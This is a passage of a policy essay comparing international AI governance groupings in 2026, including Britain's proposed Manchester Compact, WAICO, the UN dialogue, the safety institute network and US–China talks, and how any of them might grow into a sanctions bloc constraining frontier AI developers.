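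This is probably the easiest arrangement for the Movement's members to accept. But without India or several other large developing countries, the smaller group would not meet the middle-power agreement's population threshold. The agreement would need either a lower threshold or a rule that counts countries that agreed only to prevent evasion. Either change would leave fewer countries to share the retaliation.

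## What are governments building instead?

Governments have formed or proposed several international groupings on AI since 2024, but none includes sanctions in its published terms. Few would change what a frontier developer may do, which is a fair test of whether a grouping limits dangerous AI. The EU's AI Act provides for fines, but it covers only the EU market.

| Grouping | Members | What members do | Penalty | Effect on frontier developers |
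|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 members, if they agree | Support four guardrails | None proposed | Depends on how strictly governments read the guardrails |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Cooperate on beneficial, safe and fair AI | None announced | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | Discuss rules | None | None |
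| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Share research and testing methods | None | Mostly through voluntary testing |
| Middle-power coalitions | Vary by issue | Whatever each coalition agrees | None so far | None so far |
| US–China dialogue | United States and China | Talk and report incidents | None announced | Unclear |

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union, in December 2026. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The leaders' summit will be in Manchester in November 2027. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four guardrails:

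- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The day before, the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, had warned Burnham that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained highly uncertain (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI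 could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Their main worry is *recursive self-improvement*, which the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* defines as automated AI research that needs no human intervention. AI agents already write code, run experiments and sometimes propose their own ideas, although people still set the priorities. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

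The Compact's effect on developers would depend mostly on how governments interpreted the first guardrail. The institute's directors say nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If governments made reliable control a condition of training, developers would have to stop work on their most capable systems until somebody found a way. Developers could carry on much as before if control were only a goal, which is the more likely outcome because the G20 works by consensus among 21 members.

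Openness and independent checks would be easier to require. Governments could make developers report serious incidents within days, or let outside experts test a model before release. But Britain has not said what would happen if a model failed the tests, so a developer could allow the testing, publish the experts' warning and release the model anyway.

Britain could regulate one frontier developer without other countries' agreement, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The government has chosen to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is a sensible choice in one respect, because a purely British law might only move research to California. But if the time horizons that METR measures keep doubling every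 3.6 months, they will grow about eightfold before the leaders meet in Manchester.

Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait for the summit, and AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks the timetable could shift dramatically, judging by Burnham's first four months in office.

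### Shanghai, Geneva and the safety institutes

China's initiative has a more formal legal basis than Britain's. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", but have announced no limits on training and no inspections.

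For a sanctions bloc, WAICO's membership matters more than its aims. Indonesia and Pakistan, two of the large countries the bloc would need if India stayed out, have now joined WAICO, which is based in China. They could still join a sanctions bloc, but a government that hoped to get Chinese models or investment through WAICO would have more to lose by sanctioning China.

The United Nations has the widest membership. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a 40-member scientific panel. The panel's first report was meant to inform the Dialogue's first meeting, held in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Neither body can bind a government, and both deal only with civilian AI. The panel could still help a sanctions coalition by providing a widely accepted account of the danger, which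 the coalition would need to persuade hesitant governments that its red lines were reasonable.

The network of AI safety institutes is smaller and more technical. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the United States and the EU launched it in November 2024 and dropped the word "safety" from its name a year later. The institutes compare testing methods and have run joint tests of models and AI agents in several languages. Most rely on developers to grant access voluntarily, so an institute may find a dangerous flaw and have no power to stop the model's release.

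### Carney's coalitions

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to form a separate coalition for each issue, made up of "partners who share enough common ground to act together". William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, quotes him approvingly and adds that middle powers should also reinvent existing institutions and build up power of their own.

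One similar idea is a charter between Canada and the EU. It has no agreed duties or penalties, but its members would have more leverage than it seems. Together they have about a fifth of world GDP, and two EU countries, the Netherlands and Germany, control the lithography chokepoint in chipmaking. But Canada and the EU have only about 6% of the world's people, far below the middle-power agreement's population condition.

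Carney's speech was mainly about keeping a choice of partners. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* cites his wish to avoid being forced to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the giant cloud-computing companies. A coalition could avoid that choice by buying AI from several suppliers, without limiting what any of them built.

### How Washington and Beijing have responded

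On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would oppose any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Earlier that day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reported that the heads of two leading American developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, were also on their way to the UN to ask for oversight.

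*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that three weeks earlier, American officials had asked the G20 not to create new bodies to govern AI, while Canada prepared to argue for more attention to safety and public trust. The American request could obstruct the Compact more than a dispute over any single rule, because somebody has to write the standards and keep them up to date. Britain may have avoided this problem by assigning the first draft to AISI, an existing body that belongs to one country.

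The United States also has its own group of countries with chokepoints, called Pax Silica. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea, which joined at its launch. Pax Silica is meant to keep chips, machines and minerals flowing between partners, while a safety embargo would require some of the same governments to stop the flow.

Trump has been much more willing to talk to China directly. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" simply as a new term for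 AI in general, so the dialogue is less ambitious than its name suggests (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This second agreement does not limit what companies may train. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

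The economist Alicia García Herrero concluded from the September summit, in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), that neither government intended to slow down and that the rest of the world was not part of the conversation. The November agreement slightly weakens the first conclusion and strengthens the second. Before either meeting, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against counting the two leaders out, and that still seems right.

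Beijing is friendlier to international bodies than Washington is, partly because it hopes to shape them. China wants to set the rules for using AI as its models catch up with American ones, according to *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Kynge, 2026). Alex Capri argues in the Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that Beijing uses UN bodies to promote Chinese standards and ties to Chinese companies, and that both governments put their economic interests ahead of safety. A safety bloc could therefore expect China to support it in speeches as long as the bloc's rules mainly constrained American companies.

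### Brokering a deal

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker between the United States and China since September. Two Chatham House articles support parts of this strategy. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that Britain should help other middle powers cooperate. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails through the G20, but only with American and Chinese support.

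The best argument for brokering is that the two countries have about nine-tenths of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters, so a limit they both accepted would cover nearly every frontier developer. Brokering is the only one of the four strategies that could directly change what most of them may do.

A broker is most useful when two sides want a deal but cannot reach one alone. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and agreed on guardrails without British help. Britain could contribute more by preparing wording and testing methods for the two governments to adopt later than by brokering, as eight countries outside the Cold War blocs tried to do in Geneva in 1962.

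*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that a crisis could lead to global coordination, and recommends preparing for one. Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did after the 2008 financial crisis, when Britain last chaired the G20, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. That crisis had already frightened all the governments Brown hosted in London, including the American one, but AI has not yet done so.

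### Building and adopting AI instead

Brookings accepts that middle powers cannot match the United States or China at every stage of AI, from chips to finished models, and recommends that they pool enough capacity to keep a real choice. President Macron of France went further at the UN in September, proposing that countries combine their money and computing power to build a shared open-source frontier model, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*.

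Pooling would not restrict any existing developer, and Macron's version would add a new one whose model anyone could copy and alter. Pooling would also be extremely expensive. A pool ten times as large as the EU's €30 billion gigafactory plan would equal about half of what five American companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026.

Pooling could still help a sanctions bloc indirectly. A country with good models of its own would have less to fear from a cut-off like the American one in June 2026, so it could more easily join an embargo. But members might come to value their own frontier project too much to limit it.

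Anton Leicht and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, favour adopting AI quickly. The strongest argument for this is that a country can gain a great deal from AI that others build, and may lose years of growth if it waits to build its own. RUSI makes a similar case for Britain and Canada, which it says struggle to put their research to practical use and are each too small to do so at scale. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, recommends an approach between building and buying, with "sovereign AI" strategies that let a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests.

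Rapid adoption gives developers more revenue to train the next model. It would also make sanctions harder, because hospitals and ministries would come to rely on the companies an embargo would target. Governments could reduce this reliance by buying systems that let them switch between suppliers.

### Neutral verification

A fourth strategy is to offer the inspections that the United States and China would need if they agreed on limits. Each would want proof that the other was complying but would be reluctant to show its own data centres to its rival. Inspectors from third countries could count the chips, examine records of training runs and tell both governments only whether the limits had been kept. This would suit the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

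Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the British government recently added £500 million for work that includes testing frontier AI. AISI may have the skills, but China would probably not accept a British body as neutral, since Britain shares intelligence with the United States. Singapore and Switzerland would be more acceptable to both powers but have fewer specialists. The best arrangement might be a team from several institutes, based in a country that both powers trust.

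Neutral verification restricts developers only after the United States and China have agreed on a limit. It could help them agree, because a limit is more useful if each can check that the other is complying. But it is hard to combine with sanctions, because a government is unlikely to admit inspectors from countries that are threatening to cut off its chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency partly solves this problem by inspecting and reporting, while the Security Council decides on any sanctions. A coalition could divide the work the same way, though the United States and China would still notice that the inspectors and the sanctions came from the same countries.

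### Rachman's doubts

In a November 2026 column, Gideon Rachman expects smaller nations to become even more dependent on the two powers. If he is right, the whole middle-power project is in doubt, and governments debating which strategy to follow have less freedom than they think.

The objection is serious for pooling, which would take years and needs American chips. It applies less to brokering and verification, which depend more on trust and expertise than on economic strength. For a sanctions bloc, Rachman's argument is mainly a warning against delay, since a coalition that waited for its members to feel more secure might have less leverage by then.

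### Which grouping could grow into a sanctions bloc?

The G20 without the two targets has the most suitable membership. On the same estimates as before, its members other than the United States, China and Russia have about 42% of world GDP and 38% of world population, not counting the smaller members of the African Union, so they would comfortably meet both 20% conditions. They also include every country with a major chipmaking chokepoint except Taiwan. If India refused, however, their share of world population would fall to about 20%, the threshold.

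G20 leaders have threatened sanctions before. At Brown's London summit in April 2009, they said they were ready to use them against tax havens that would not share information. The OECD then listed four countries that had not promised to meet its standard: Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay. All four made the promise within a week. But these were small economies facing a united G20, whereas an AI bloc would be threatening two G20 members.

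The Compact could grow in this direction if the United States or China refused to sign and the other governments adopted the same standards anyway. They would need to add at least five things:

1. a limit precise enough to measure, such as a ceiling on training or a ban on fully automated AI research
2. a treaty duty to apply that limit to developers, chipmakers and data centres
3. restrictions on trade with countries that do not accept it
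4. a way to declare a breach without American or Chinese consent
5. a fund for members that suffer retaliation.

Britain would also have to give up its role as a broker, since neither power would trust a mediator that was organising an embargo against it.

The other groupings are better suited to supplying parts of a sanctions bloc. The safety institutes could provide inspectors if members gave them a legal right of access and found a way to work without the American institute. The UN panel could provide evidence. A Canada–EU charter could be the first draft of the treaty, because neither target of the sanctions would have a vote on it. WAICO has the legal form of a bloc but is the least likely to become a neutral one, because China hosts it and would probably not let it sanction Chinese developers.

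Governments could start with export licences instead of an embargo. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could license exports of chipmaking machines and memory only to customers whose chips go to developers that accept independent testing. This is close to the suggestion that ASML service only factories whose customers follow the rules. It would attach a penalty to the Compact's third guardrail without singling out a country. Washington might still retaliate, and chipmakers would have to track where their chips went. But a developer that refused testing would lose part of its chip supply, a stronger penalty than any of today's groupings could impose.
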